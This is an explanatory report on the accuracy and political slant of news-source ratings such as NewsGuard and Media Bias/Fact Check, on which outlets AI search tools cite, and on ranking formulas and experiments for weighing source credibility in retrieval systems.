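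Source ratings are a weak guide to the accuracy of health articles. The *Monant Medical Misinformation Dataset* (2022) contains 51,000 pairings of a medical article with a fact-checked claim. Among pairs with a clear verdict, about 56% of those from unreliable sources were false, compared with 46% from reliable ones. But software assigned these verdicts, and its mistakes could have hidden a larger difference.

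The best evidence in favour of the ratings comes from Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*. They had a language model judge 25,141 articles from 300 domains without telling it which domain each came from. A simple program then predicted Media Bias/Fact Check's factual rating of each domain with 90% accuracy from those judgements alone. The ratings therefore seem to reflect something in the articles and not just a site's reputation. However, the model checked each article against Google results, which may favour the same established publishers that raters do.

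### Al Jazeera and the 57% figure

Raters can also disagree because they measure different things. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (Siskind, 2026), a study for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington policy institute, found state-aligned propaganda in 57% of AI responses. In October and November 2025, researchers put about 180 questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on the wars in Gaza and Ukraine and the tensions between China and Taiwan. Some questions were neutral and others favoured one side, and all ended with "Cite your sources."

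Siskind counts an outlet as state-aligned if it repeats a government's agenda and lacks editorial independence. FDD's regional experts classified every source by hand. They left out the BBC, which is publicly funded but editorially independent. They included Al Jazeera because Qatar's government provides most of its funding, members of the ruling family run it, and Qatar restricts its press.

Editors of the English Wikipedia list Al Jazeera as generally reliable. The two verdicts are compatible because FDD's experts asked who controls the outlet, while Wikipedia's editors asked whether it has a reputation for checking facts.

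The choice of definition could change the 57% a lot. Al Jazeera was the most cited news outlet in the study, with 228 citations, so at most 228 answers cited it. If all three chatbots answered every question, there were about 540 answers, and about 308 of them cited a source on FDD's list. Taking Al Jazeera off the list would leave a figure between 15% and 57%, depending on how many of the answers that cited it also cited another listed source. FDD has put its data online, so a critic could work out the exact number.

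The list also includes the South China Morning Post, Singapore's Channel News Asia, Chinese embassies, the Kremlin's website and the constitution of the People's Republic of China. One of the neutral questions asked for Russia's stated justifications for invading Ukraine, and the Kremlin's website is an excellent source for those. In a count of citations, citing the Kremlin for its own justifications counts the same as relying on it for casualty figures.

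The results also depended on how the researchers accessed the chatbots. Al Jazeera appeared for 70% of Gaza questions in the ordinary chat apps but for 45% through the programming interface (API).

Siskind's concern is still reasonable. Qatar has mediated between Israel and Hamas, so someone reading about the negotiations would want to know that it funds Al Jazeera. Some of the citations are also hard to defend under any definition. When asked for the latest casualty figures in Ukraine, Claude cited Pravda, which Siskind describes as a network of fraudulent portals that launder Russian state news.

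Siskind recommends that AI companies label state-aligned outlets and rank them lower. A label would disclose ownership without implying that the reporting is false. Ranking an outlet lower is a bigger step and would be easier to justify with evidence about accuracy, which the study didn't systematically measure.

### What agreement leaves undecided

For sites like Natural News, it hardly matters who decides. Natural News has the lowest possible combined score in Lin and colleagues' data, and Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted it. Who decides matters far more for outlets near a cut-off, partisan outlets in the middle of the scale, and state-owned outlets with good reporters. It also matters for every source the schemes don't cover.

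Many domains have no rating. Broniatowski and colleagues found ratings for only 2.6% of the domains in their data, although these accounted for 47% of the links. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) could match NewsGuard scores to 16% of the posts that contained links on that social network. Many of the other links presumably didn't lead to news.

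About 76% of the sources in NewsGuard's database are American, and a score may not mean quite the same thing in every country. German outlets average 77 and American outlets 57. Lühring and colleagues advise researchers to consider national traditions of journalism when comparing outlets from different countries.

Among rated outlets in Austria, Germany, France and Italy, local news gets the highest scores of any category. The unrated local papers left out by a chatbot limited to approved sources may therefore include many good ones.

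Specialist sites need a different kind of check. Broniatowski and colleagues put all government and university sites in the top group without scoring each one. That worked well enough in 2020, but the same rule would now put the CDC's rewritten page on vaccines and autism in the top group.

Domain ratings can't distinguish between individual writers who share a platform. A single score for Medium would apply to both a careful epidemiologist and a crank. Lin and colleagues left YouTube, Medium, WordPress and Blogspot out of their analysis because these platforms aren't usually considered news sites.

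A rating can also become outdated when an outlet changes its owner or methods, as CNET did. To address this, Eldifrawi and colleagues gave full weight to articles from an outlet's most recent year, half weight to the year before, a third to the year before that, and so on. This raised the accuracy of their predictions from 90% to 95%. But an outlet sold in June would still be judged partly on what it published that January.

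Reading the articles may also be the best way to assess a new outlet. Eldifrawi and colleagues included 30 domains that appeared after their language model's release. An older method, which relied heavily on what a model already knew about a site, made most of its mistakes on those domains.

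## Whether ratings and AI citations are politically slanted

People who suspect political bias in how AI systems choose sources often claim both that rating organisations unfairly mark down conservative outlets and that AI systems cite left-leaning outlets more than right-leaning ones. Either claim could be true without the other. AI companies apparently don't use NewsGuard's scores for domestic news, so a slant in those scores couldn't explain what ChatGPT cites. A system with fair ratings might still cite one side more often if that side's outlets were more accurate or more numerous.

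### The gap in the scores

The Media Research Center has compared NewsGuard's average scores for outlets that AllSides places on the left and on the right. Its first comparison found a gap of 27 points, according to *The MRC's Loud And Lame War On NewsGuard* in ConWebWatch, a newsletter hostile to the group. A later one found a gap of 25 points, according to the Washington Examiner's *Media ‘watchdog’ grades with heavy left-wing bias*. In the later comparison, outlets on the left, such as USA Today and the Washington Post, averaged 91 out of 100. Outlets on the right, such as Fox News, the Daily Wire and the New York Post, averaged 66, which is still above NewsGuard's cut-off of 60.

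The group also thinks some outlets were treated leniently. USA Today had a perfect score despite a scandal over a reporter who fabricated sources. Politico and the Washington Post had perfect scores although the group believes they had tried to bury the story of Hunter Biden's laptop.

The Washington Free Beacon reports that NewsGuard gives Newsmax 20 points, The Federalist 17.5 and One America News Network 22.5, all well below the 44.5 it gives China Daily. The newspaper also found that 20 NewsGuard executives and advisers donated to Democratic candidates between 2015 and 2022, and six to Republicans. The donations may suggest a motive, but they don't show that anyone changed a score.

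Some of NewsGuard's evidence against Newsmax relies heavily on judgement. One example is an interview about the killing of Renée Good in Minneapolis, in which a safety consultant concluded from video that Good had been accelerating towards an immigration agent. Analyses by the Washington Post and the New York Times contradicted that conclusion. A critic could fairly ask how often NewsGuard's analysts test a liberal outlet's claims against conservative newspapers. NewsGuard's Matt Skibinski replied that Newsmax had published enough false or misleading claims to fail the criterion, and that NewsGuard rates many other conservative sites as credible. Fox News scores 20 points higher than the left-leaning channel MSNBC.

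Other raters have similar gaps. According to The Daily Wire, the Media Research Center found that Ad Fontes Media called 64% of left-leaning outlets reliable but only 32% of right-leaning ones. Ad Fontes Media's *The Left and Right Agree We're Biased* gives more lopsided figures, with 29% of right-leaning outlets rated low, against 2.9% of left-leaning ones. The company tentatively suggests that this is because there are fewer right-leaning journalists and because right-leaning outlets do less reporting on subjects such as science and international affairs. Its panels include a right-leaning analyst, so an all-liberal staff can't explain the gap, though something in its method still could.

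### Why the averages can't settle it

A group's average score depends on which outlets are in it as well as on how the rater treats them. Suppose a fair rater scores ten left-leaning and ten right-leaning outlets. The left-leaning outlets are all established newspapers that deserve 90, while the right-leaning group has five newspapers that deserve 90 and five campaign sites that deserve 40. The averages are 90 and 65, a gap of 25 points, even though the rater applied the same standard to every outlet.

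Equal average ratings for conservative and liberal outlets wouldn't prove that the ratings were fair. If conservative outlets deserved an average of 90 and liberal ones 80, a rater who took ten points off every conservative outlet would give both groups an average of 80.

The Complexity Science Hub defends NewsGuard's ratings. Jula Lühring, who led the Hub's study of NewsGuard's database, says that right-wing sources without professional editorial practices have flooded the American media system. Small, highly partisan sites tend to lack the procedures and disclosures that earn points from NewsGuard. The sites that NewsGuard had missed didn't lean systematically to either side, so its choice of sites probably doesn't create the gap between left- and right-leaning sources' scores. The gap also appears in Germany and Austria, where left-leaning sources score nearly twice as high on average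 as right-leaning ones.

This answers the charge that NewsGuard applies its criteria unevenly better than it answers objections to the criteria themselves. The Free Beacon lost 12.5 points for not declaring a conservative view. If newspapers that don't declare a liberal view keep those points, the Free Beacon has a real grievance. Someone could check by listing every outlet that fails the criterion on opinion, along with the articles that led the analysts to fail it.

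NewsGuard gives some left-wing outlets low ratings. *MurkySky* (2025), a study of news on the social network Bluesky, found that 53% of the content from unreliable sources came from outlets on the left and 17% from outlets on the right. MSNBC and Daily Kos were among the most popular unreliable sources. These percentages can't show whether NewsGuard is equally strict with both sides, because they mostly reflect Bluesky's users, who share far more left-leaning news of every kind.

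### Ratings from both parties

One way to test whether fact-checkers' politics cause the gap is to replace the fact-checkers. Mohsen Mosleh of the Oxford Internet Institute and four colleagues did this in a study of Twitter, *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024). They sampled 9,000 people who had posted election hashtags in October 2020, half of them for Joe Biden and half for Donald Trump. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 4.5% of the Biden group and 19.6% of the Trump group.

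The researchers then judged the news links these people had shared before the election, using trust ratings of 60 sites from eight professional fact-checkers and, separately, from politically balanced groups of ordinary people. By both sets of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. According to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*, 970 people supplied the lay ratings, and the Trump group still shared far more low-quality links when only the Republicans' ratings were counted.

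So the difference in what the two groups shared doesn't depend on liberal fact-checkers. The researchers found similar patterns in seven other datasets from 2016 to 2023, which included people in 16 countries. They conclude that unequal suspensions alone aren't evidence of bias, though they don't rule out that Twitter was also biased.

The study is less informative about individual conservative outlets. It measured what politically active Twitter users shared, and two-thirds of the 60 sites were hyper-partisan or published fabrications. The balanced panel rated the New York Post and the Daily Mail relatively highly, as it did the New York Times and the Washington Post, but Wikipedia's editors have deprecated the Daily Mail. Replacing professional raters with ordinary people would probably make little difference to sites that invent stories, but it might help some well-known conservative newspapers.

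X's Community Notes, which need approval from opposing camps, allow a similar test with individual posts. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) examined notes on English-language posts from January 2023 to June 2024. Of the 19,569 approved notes, 70% were on posts by Republicans and 30% on posts by Democrats. The imbalance was largest on health, where Republicans had written 82% of the flagged posts, and smallest on the economy, at 64%.

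Of the notes volunteers proposed, 60% were on Republicans' posts. The requirement for agreement widened this imbalance, because 10.4% of the notes on Republicans' posts passed, compared with 6.8% of those on Democrats' posts. It should have narrowed the imbalance if volunteers had just been attacking their opponents. Republicans didn't outnumber Democrats in a random sample of posts on X, so greater numbers can't explain the imbalance either.

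The ratio is somewhat uncertain, since Renault and colleagues had to infer each person's party, and one of their methods gave 1.7 to one. The notes are also about posts, many of which don't link to any outlet, so they don't measure how accurate Fox News is. But the two studies make it hard to argue that raters' politics explain the whole gap.

Whether NewsGuard is unfair to particular conservative outlets remains open, but a blind test could settle it. Researchers would sample articles from outlets on both sides, remove the names, and have politically mixed teams record the factual errors. If conservative outlets had lower NewsGuard scores than liberal outlets with the same error rate, the critics would be right, at least about the points for accuracy. If the scores matched once error rates were taken into account, the gap would reflect the quality of the journalism. AllSides (2025) already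 runs blind surveys on political lean. In December 2025, 420 people rated content from MS NOW, MSNBC's new name, without knowing the source, and Democrats, independents and Republicans all placed it on the left. The same design would work for accuracy, though checking facts takes much longer than judging slant.

### What AI search tools cite

The best evidence on citations in everyday use comes from AI Search Arena, because its users ask their own questions. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,087 citations that 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity produced between March and May 2025. Only 9% were to news outlets. Yang classified these outlets by their audience's politics and by the combined quality score from Lin and colleagues, counting scores above 0.5 as high quality.

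| Provider | News citations to left-leaning outlets | News citations to right-leaning outlets | High-quality share, among outlets with a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 0.3% | 96.2% |
| Google | 26.3% | 0.8% | 92.2% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 1.2% | 89.7% |

Most of the other news citations went to outlets that Yang classed as centrist. Left-leaning outlets received about 20 times as many citations as right-leaning ones from Perplexity's models and nearly 50 times as many from OpenAI's. The lean remained after Yang adjusted for the topic and wording of the questions. A preference for quality can't fully explain the lean, since Fox News's combined score of 0.53 would count as high quality.

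Commercial deals may be part of the explanation. Reuters and the Associated Press, which both supply content directly to OpenAI, received 35% of its models' news citations. But News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal and the New York Post, is also a partner, and neither newspaper was among the 20 outlets OpenAI's models cited most.

In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, the political lean and quality of the outlets had no significant effect on which answer users preferred. Users tended to prefer longer answers. But most of the questions were about subjects such as technology, sport and entertainment, and people might look more closely at the sources for an answer about abortion or immigration.

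Ordinary search engines also lean left, so AI may not have made things worse. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, put 55,936 queries, mostly from American trending topics, to six AI search tools and to Google and Bing. By Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, the sources from all eight were left of centre on average. Gemini drew 6.4% of its rated citations from far-left sources. Zhang and colleagues call Grok the least neutral because the lean of its sources averaged exactly zero in only 16% of answers. That test is odd because an answer with one slightly left-leaning source fails it as badly as an answer full of far-left sources.

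Google's AI Overviews may lean less to the left than the search results below them. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran 24,000 queries covering 243 countries in 2024 and 2025. The AI answers cited significantly fewer left-leaning sources than ordinary search did, and more centrist and right-leaning ones. They also cited more low-credibility sources, so the shift wasn't obviously an improvement. Yang mentions a similar result from Jaidka and Furniturewala, who found that a search tool built on an OpenAI model leaned slightly less to the left than Google News but returned more low-quality material.

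### How the measure changes the result

Researchers can measure an outlet's political lean by its audience, by expert judgement or by the text of its articles, and the same citation may count differently depending on the method.

Yang's measure comes from more than 1.5 million Twitter users whose accounts researchers had matched to voter registrations. An outlet's score runs from −1 (shared mainly by Democrats) to 1 (shared mainly by Republicans), and Yang treated everything between −0.33 and 0.33 as the centre. That range includes the New York Times, CNN, the Guardian and the Associated Press. AllSides (2025) rated the AP "Lean Left" in 2023 and moved it to "Left" in 2024. The AP received 12.2% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, so reclassifying it as left-leaning would raise the left-leaning share of those citations from 14.5% to about 27%.

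The politics of an outlet's readers can also differ from its editorial line. Pew Research Center found that 16% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans regularly get news from the Wall Street Journal, whose editorial page is conservative. Pew warns that its figures describe audiences, not content. An audience can shift when a politician tells supporters to avoid a newspaper, even if the reporting stays the same. The direction of the lean also varies by country. Using an audience measure in Iceland, Einarsson and colleagues found that 57% of the citations they could classify went to outlets with right-leaning readers.

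Experts who label outlets can consider what each one publishes, but they must decide where the political centre is. Software may then copy their judgement. Ad Fontes Media, for example, has trained an AI model on its analysts' ratings of articles, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

Judging an outlet's slant from the text of its articles should avoid relying on its reputation. *Media Bias Detector* (2025) describes a tool that does this with a language model. Its developers found that the model associated climate change and women's healthcare with Democrats, and immigration and crime with Republicans, whatever the article argued. An outlet that wrote a lot about crime would therefore look conservative. Comparing articles about the same event is safer because the topic is the same.

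### Whether models respond to the outlet or the article

Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, used articles about the same events to find out why models prefer some sources. They collected 1,340 pairs of short news passages from 2024. In each pair, AllSides had labelled one passage left-leaning and the other right-leaning. They gave a model both passages, the outlets' names and a question answerable from either passage, and asked it to answer with citations. They tested each pair in both orders, since models can favour whichever passage comes first.

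The researchers scored each model with a simple formula:

*preference = (left citations − right citations) ÷ (left citations + right citations) × 100*

On a scale where 0 means no preference and 100 means that a model cited only left-leaning passages, the five models scored between 5.0 and 10.6. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9.2. A score of 10.6 means that about 55 of every 100 citations went to left-leaning passages and 45 to right-leaning ones.

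Dai and colleagues then removed the outlets' names, and in another test swapped them, so that the conservative passage carried the liberal outlet's name. They concluded that the models favoured outlets they could identify as left-leaning, rather than left-leaning content. The models could identify an outlet's politics almost perfectly from its name but were poor at inferring it from the text. Simple instructions to avoid political bias made the preference stronger, so a deployer can't rely on a line in the system prompt to fix the problem.

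However, a model might prefer a famous liberal newspaper to a small conservative one because of its fame or its reputation for accuracy, not its politics. The outlets that AllSides places on the left include several large newspapers and broadcasters that raters score highly, and *Whose Facts Win?* found that models favour popular sources. To separate these explanations from a political preference, someone would have to repeat the swap with outlets that are equally well known and reliable.

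*How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) leaves the same question open. The models were given ten outlets from across the political spectrum. They mostly cited the Washington Post, the New York Times and CNN, and seldom cited the Washington Examiner, the New York Post or Fox News. The pattern was clear in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini went outside the list for 99.4% of its citations, so its results provide almost no evidence of which of the ten it favors.

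The preference Dai and colleagues measured is also far too small to produce the Arena results by itself. A 55 to 45 split is about 1.2 to one, while the Arena models cited left-leaning outlets 20 to 50 times as often as right-leaning ones. The two studies define lean differently, but most of the imbalance probably arises before the model reads anything. The search index might contain fewer conservative outlets, the search engine might rank them lower, or those outlets might publish less on the subjects people ask about.

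A researcher could use search logs to find out whether a slant in AI citations comes from the model or from the pages it has to choose from. The researcher would put current political questions to an AI system, record every page the search returned, and compare those pages with the ones the system cited. If the returned pages already leaned heavily to one side, the cause would lie in the search or in the supply of articles. If they were balanced but the model usually chose the liberal one from two equally relevant and reliable pages, the model would be slanted. The finding would be much more convincing if it held both when political leaning was measured by audience and when it was rated by experts.

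### What the answers mention

An AI system can also favour a party by mentioning it more often, whatever sources it cites. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, tested four search engines, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot just before the 2024 European Parliament and American presidential elections. Automated browsers in five European countries and 15 American counties made neutral requests, such as whom to vote for. The researchers counted the parties, politicians and issues in the headlines and web addresses on nearly 4,360 results pages and in 205 chatbot answers.

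In Europe, the radical right's share of political mentions on Google was 30 percentage points above its share in the polls, 32 points above its share of the 2019 vote and 17 points above its share of media coverage. ChatGPT also mentioned the radical right more than polls and past election results would predict, but not more than the media did, and it gave extra attention to the Greens. In the United States, 83% of the issues in Google's results mattered more to Republican voters than to Democratic ones. Without the economy, the figure was 62%.

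These results are compatible with a left-wing lean in citations, because a liberal newspaper that warns readers about a far-right party also mentions that party. Damião and colleagues didn't measure whether the mentions were friendly, but they argue that visibility can win votes regardless of tone. ChatGPT answered without web access in this test, so its results reflect what it had learned in training, not which pages it chose. Still, the same search system could be called left-wing or right-wing depending on whether someone counted its citations or its mentions of parties.

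### Three meanings of neutrality

Damião and colleagues compared the mentions with several benchmarks because there is no agreed view of what a neutral distribution would look like. Citations raise the same problem, since a neutral system might use equal numbers of outlets from each side, hold every outlet to the same standard, or match the politics of the population.

An invented region shows how these can conflict. Two-thirds of its people lean right. Its five left-leaning outlets have reliability scores of 95, 90, 85, 80 and 40, and its five right-leaning outlets have 90, 75, 55, 50 and 30. An AI system can use six of the ten.

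| Rule | Left-leaning outlets used | Right-leaning outlets used | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same standard (60 or above) | 95, 90, 85, 80 | 90, 75 | 85.8 |
| Equal numbers | 95, 90, 85 | 90, 75, 55 | 81.7 |
| Matching the population | 95, 90 | 90, 75, 55, 50 | 75.8 |

Each row is neutral under its own rule but biased under the other two. The system could accept equal numbers from each side and still avoid weak outlets by taking only the best two from each. But it would then reject left-leaning outlets that scored 85 and 80 while accepting a right-leaning one that scored 75, so it would still apply different standards to the two sides.

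The example assumes that the scores are fair. If the raters had taken ten points off every right-leaning outlet for its politics, the outlet that scored 55 should have scored 65 and passed. A developer that defends a lopsided list by appealing to equal standards therefore needs good evidence that its ratings aren't slanted.

Much of the political argument is between people who mean different things by "bias". The Media Research Center counted Apple News stories and treated unequal numbers as a sign of bias, while Mosleh and his colleagues point out that equal standards can produce unequal results. The American rules on buying AI models require neutrality without specifying whether that means equal results or equal standards.

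For questions of fact, it seems best to hold every outlet to the same standard. If a voter asks how Dana Whitlock voted on the library closure, an outlet with the wrong answer adds nothing, whatever its politics. But if the voter asks what residents think of the closure, an answer drawn from four accurate left-leaning papers might get every fact right and still miss why most of the town disagrees with them. For that question, the system should look for the range of views residents hold, including views from outlets it wouldn't trust for the vote count.

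## How much weight a source rating should carry in a retrieval system

Even a fair rating has no effect until a developer decides how the system will use it. A mistaken low rating can hide a good newspaper from every user if the system removes low-rated sources, but it matters much less if the system only adds a note beside the link.

A developer has five main options. The system can exclude low-rated sources before the model sees them. It can keep them but rank them lower, either by multiplying each page's relevance by a weight for its source or by adding the two together. It can show the model each source's rating and let the model take it into account. Or it can only label the citations.

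*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes how researchers excluded unapproved sources when building a Japanese test of AI fact-checkers. They took the top 30 search results for each query and kept only pages from 1,397 approved domains. The list covered government bodies, universities, newspapers, listed companies and sites that Japanese Wikipedia cites repeatedly. It left out blogs because the researchers couldn't consistently establish who was responsible for them. That is reasonable in an experiment, but it also excludes expert writing, such as an epidemiologist's blog.

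Labelling sources, as NewsGuard's browser extension does, is the gentlest option. A label can't make an answer better or worse, so it suits ratings the developer isn't sure about.

### Multiplying and adding

The two ranking options look like a technical detail, but they can put the same pages in opposite orders. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply:

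*score = similarity × source weight*

Similarity measures how close a page is in meaning to the question, with 1 as a perfect match. The weight depends on the type of source: 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for organisations' reports, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for users' posts, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated pages. The researchers chose these weights by judgement, for health questions, and don't claim they are the best.

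Li and Zubiaga (2025), in *RAVE*, add instead:

*score = 0.6 × relevance + 0.4 × credibility*

The credibility scores run from 0.4 to 1.0 and depend on the source's web domain. Wikipedia, Reuters, the BBC and Nature are all in the top category. The category for established news seems to rely on words such as "times" and "post" in the address, which a site imitating a local newspaper could easily include.

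Suppose a search finds a blog page that matches the question closely and a news page that matches it less well. The table shows how both pages score under each of the two formulas, using the first paper's source weights.

| Page | Similarity | Source weight | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.420 | 0.704 |
| News | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.465 | 0.672 |

The system ranks the news page above the blog if it multiplies the scores, but below it if it adds them. The ratings and what is known about each page are the same either way, so whoever chose the formula decided which page to trust.

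Small changes to the weights can also reverse the order. Under multiplication, the blog would rank higher if its weight were 0.56 instead of 0.50. Under addition, the news page would rank higher, by 0.685 to 0.670, if relevance and credibility counted equally. Li and Zubiaga tried relevance weights between 0.3 and 0.8 and settled on 0.6 because it worked well on one set of tweets about COVID-19, and they didn't tune it again for other material.

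Multiplying similarity by widely spaced credibility weights nearly excludes low-rated sources. An AI-generated page that matched the question perfectly would score 0.30, and a peer-reviewed article with a similarity of 0.32 would beat it. Adding credibility to similarity raises the score of a prestigious source even when its page is off topic. A Reuters article with a similarity of 0.1 and full credibility would score 0.46, ahead of a blog page with a similarity of 0.4, which would score 0.44.

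For the question about Dana Whitlock's vote on the library, adding would probably work better than multiplying. The town's weekly paper is likely to count as an unknown source, with a weight of 0.35, which is lower than a blog's. Suppose its report of the vote has a similarity of 0.90, and a national newspaper's feature about library closures elsewhere has 0.45. Multiplying gives the report 0.315 and the feature 0.338, so the article that doesn't mention Whitlock ranks first. Adding gives the report 0.68 and the feature 0.57, so the report ranks first.

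### What the experiments found

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested their weights on ten health questions and a collection of 120 documents, ten of which they had written to be misleading. Weighting raised the share of relevant pages in the top five results from 48% to 72%. But they defined relevance by topic, so this doesn't show that the pages were more accurate.

The weights only slightly reduced the misleading pages' share of the top five, from 32% to 28%. The share fell on four questions, stayed the same on four and rose on two. The researchers think that on those two questions the weights pushed down harmless low-rated pages and let misleading ones move up. The test was fairly easy, since every misleading page carried a low weight. A false page with a government or journal label would have reached the top five more easily.

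They then varied the gap between the highest and lowest weights, using four questions. With ranking by similarity alone, 50% of the pages were relevant. A gap of 0.25 raised the figure to 55%, a gap of 0.65 raised it to 80%, and a gap of 0.89 raised it no further. Four questions are too few to show where the improvement stops, and the researchers call their results exploratory.

In another run, the system adjusted its weights after each question, using feedback from researchers who already knew the right answers. The government's weight as a source rose from 0.90 to 0.995 in ten questions. Blogs never reached the top five, so their weight never changed. A real system that learned this way could make its first guesses permanent, because it would get no feedback on sources it never used.

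RAVE's gains were small. Its task was to spot which statements are checkable, not which are true. On the COVID-19 tweets it was right 83.3% of the time, against 82.9% when the model received the search engine's top three snippets. On political speech it was right 70.1% of the time, against 70.0% when the model received three snippets chosen at random. The model also saw the credibility scores in its prompt, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the ranking formula from the effect of showing the scores.

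Reliability is a poor guide when the system ignores relevance. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) had a model answer questions from up to 1,000 simulated sources. It answered 68.9% correctly when it used the four most reliable sources regardless of whether they covered the question, and 76.8% when it used the four most reliable sources that had relevant information.

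*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison of the options. The researchers used questions that require linking facts from several Wikipedia documents, and added one convincing false document to each question's set. They tested several ways of using credibility scores, first with perfect scores and then with scores estimated by a language model. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers for Llama 3 8B, a small model, on 1,000 questions.

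| How the system used the scores | Perfect scores | Estimated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded low-scored documents | 49.9% | 38.6% |
| Showed the scores to the model | 48.4% | 38.5% |
| Reduced the model's attention to low-scored documents | 50.8% | 33.4% |
| Scored single claims, not whole documents | 53.4% | 40.3% |

Without any scores, the false document cut correct answers from 49.9% to 19.3%, barely above the 18.9% the model got with no documents. Every method recovered much of the loss. In this test, the accuracy of the scores mattered far more than whether the system excluded documents or showed the model their scores. A developer with mediocre ratings would probably gain more from improving them than from refining how the system applies them.

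The last row of the table is the method Jiang and colleagues propose. It breaks each document into short statements, gives each statement a credibility score from 0 to 10, and adds credibility to relevance much as RAVE does. Its main attraction is that it can keep a true statement even when it comes from a low-credibility document. In one test with perfect scores, a version of the method did slightly better as the number of low-credibility documents rose. Jiang and colleagues hypothesize that it was finding correct facts inside those documents. If they are right, excluding the documents would have discarded those facts.

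The method is weak for local news because a language model scores each statement using information from its training, partly by checking whether the people and things mentioned are real and established. It can reject a false claim about Einstein's Nobel Prize, but it has no basis for judging a claim about Whitlock and might mark down a true one because she wasn't in its training data.

### Whether models heed a rating they can see

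Showing the model a rating seems like a good compromise only if the model responds to it, because the model can then weigh the source against everything else on the page. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) found that even advanced models of the time, such as ChatGPT, showed limited sensitivity to credibility labels in the prompt. The researchers had to train models on about 15,000 examples to make them use the labels.

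Newer models vary widely in how much weight they give a source's track record. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models invented cases in which two sources disagreed. One source had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four of eight. They asked each model which source had the better record and, separately, which version of events it would back. Then they swapped the two records and measured how much the model's answer about which version to back changed.

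| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choice after the swap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

All six models could identify the better source, but Qwen3.8 made the same choices whichever source had the better record. GPT-6 Sol always chose the version from the source with the better record, which is sensible when nothing else separates the two versions. A deployer that adds ratings to its prompts therefore has to test them on the model it uses, and test them again when it changes models.

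The wording of the prompt also matters. With Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts beside the question raised the effect of the swap from 1 point to about 26. When the prompt set the facts out source by source and included a rule on how to weigh the evidence, the effect rose to 64 points. A smaller Qwen model hardly responded to track records under any of these prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested these changes on only three models, all from the same family.

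Models do worse still when they get only an outlet's name. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named news site had given a different figure. They used 132 real sites and took each site's reliability from the combined score by Lin and colleagues. The size of the models' revisions barely correlated with the site's reliability (0.03) or its popularity (0.07), where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Larger and newer models did no better, although the newest tested was GPT-5, which is now well behind the best.

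Ashkinaze and colleagues also asked the models to rate each site before revising their answers. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the combined score, and their revisions followed their own ratings only moderately, with a correlation of 0.46. A developer could replace the models' ratings with good ones, but that would not make the models follow ratings more closely. In a similar experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model judged the trustworthiness of its documents before rewriting its answers, and its score on a test of common misconceptions rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

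A developer might instead want the model to pay less attention to the outlet and more to the evidence. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) tested models that can read images of news pages and found that, by default, an outlet's brand outweighed the evidence in the article. An instruction to weigh only the evidence cut this effect by 89%. But *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* found that telling models to disregard their preferences among sources was largely ineffective when they chose between news stories. Instructions seem unreliable whether they tell a model to give sources more weight or less, and the weak effect of the Icelandic service's list of trusted sites fits that pattern.

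Letting the model judge the evidence also has risks. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a figure. One source backed its estimate with statistics that were sometimes impossible, such as a margin of error far too small for a survey of 2,400 people. When asked to review that claim alone, all six models nearly always caught the impossible margin. But in the discussion, the source influenced them almost as much as when its statistics were valid.

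Warnings made the models discount valid statistics as well as impossible ones. Pradhan and Goley measured influence on a scale from 0, where the model followed the other sources, to 1, where it followed the source with the statistics. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. A checklist naming the exact errors to look for lowered these scores to 0.28 and 0.50. The model distinguished between the two somewhat better, but the source with valid statistics also lost considerable influence, and no real deployer would know in advance which errors to list.

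### Weighing claims instead of sources

The case for weighing claims rests on how a source's record translates into odds on a particular claim. Suppose a source is right 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions and is equally likely to err in either direction. When it reports that something happened, the odds change as follows, where *p* is the share of the time that the source is right:

*new odds = old odds × p ÷ (1 − p)*

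For this source, that means multiplying the odds by 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3. If the claim was as likely true as false beforehand, it is now 75% likely to be true. If it started at 10%, it rises only to 25%, so a surprising claim from a fairly good source is still probably false.

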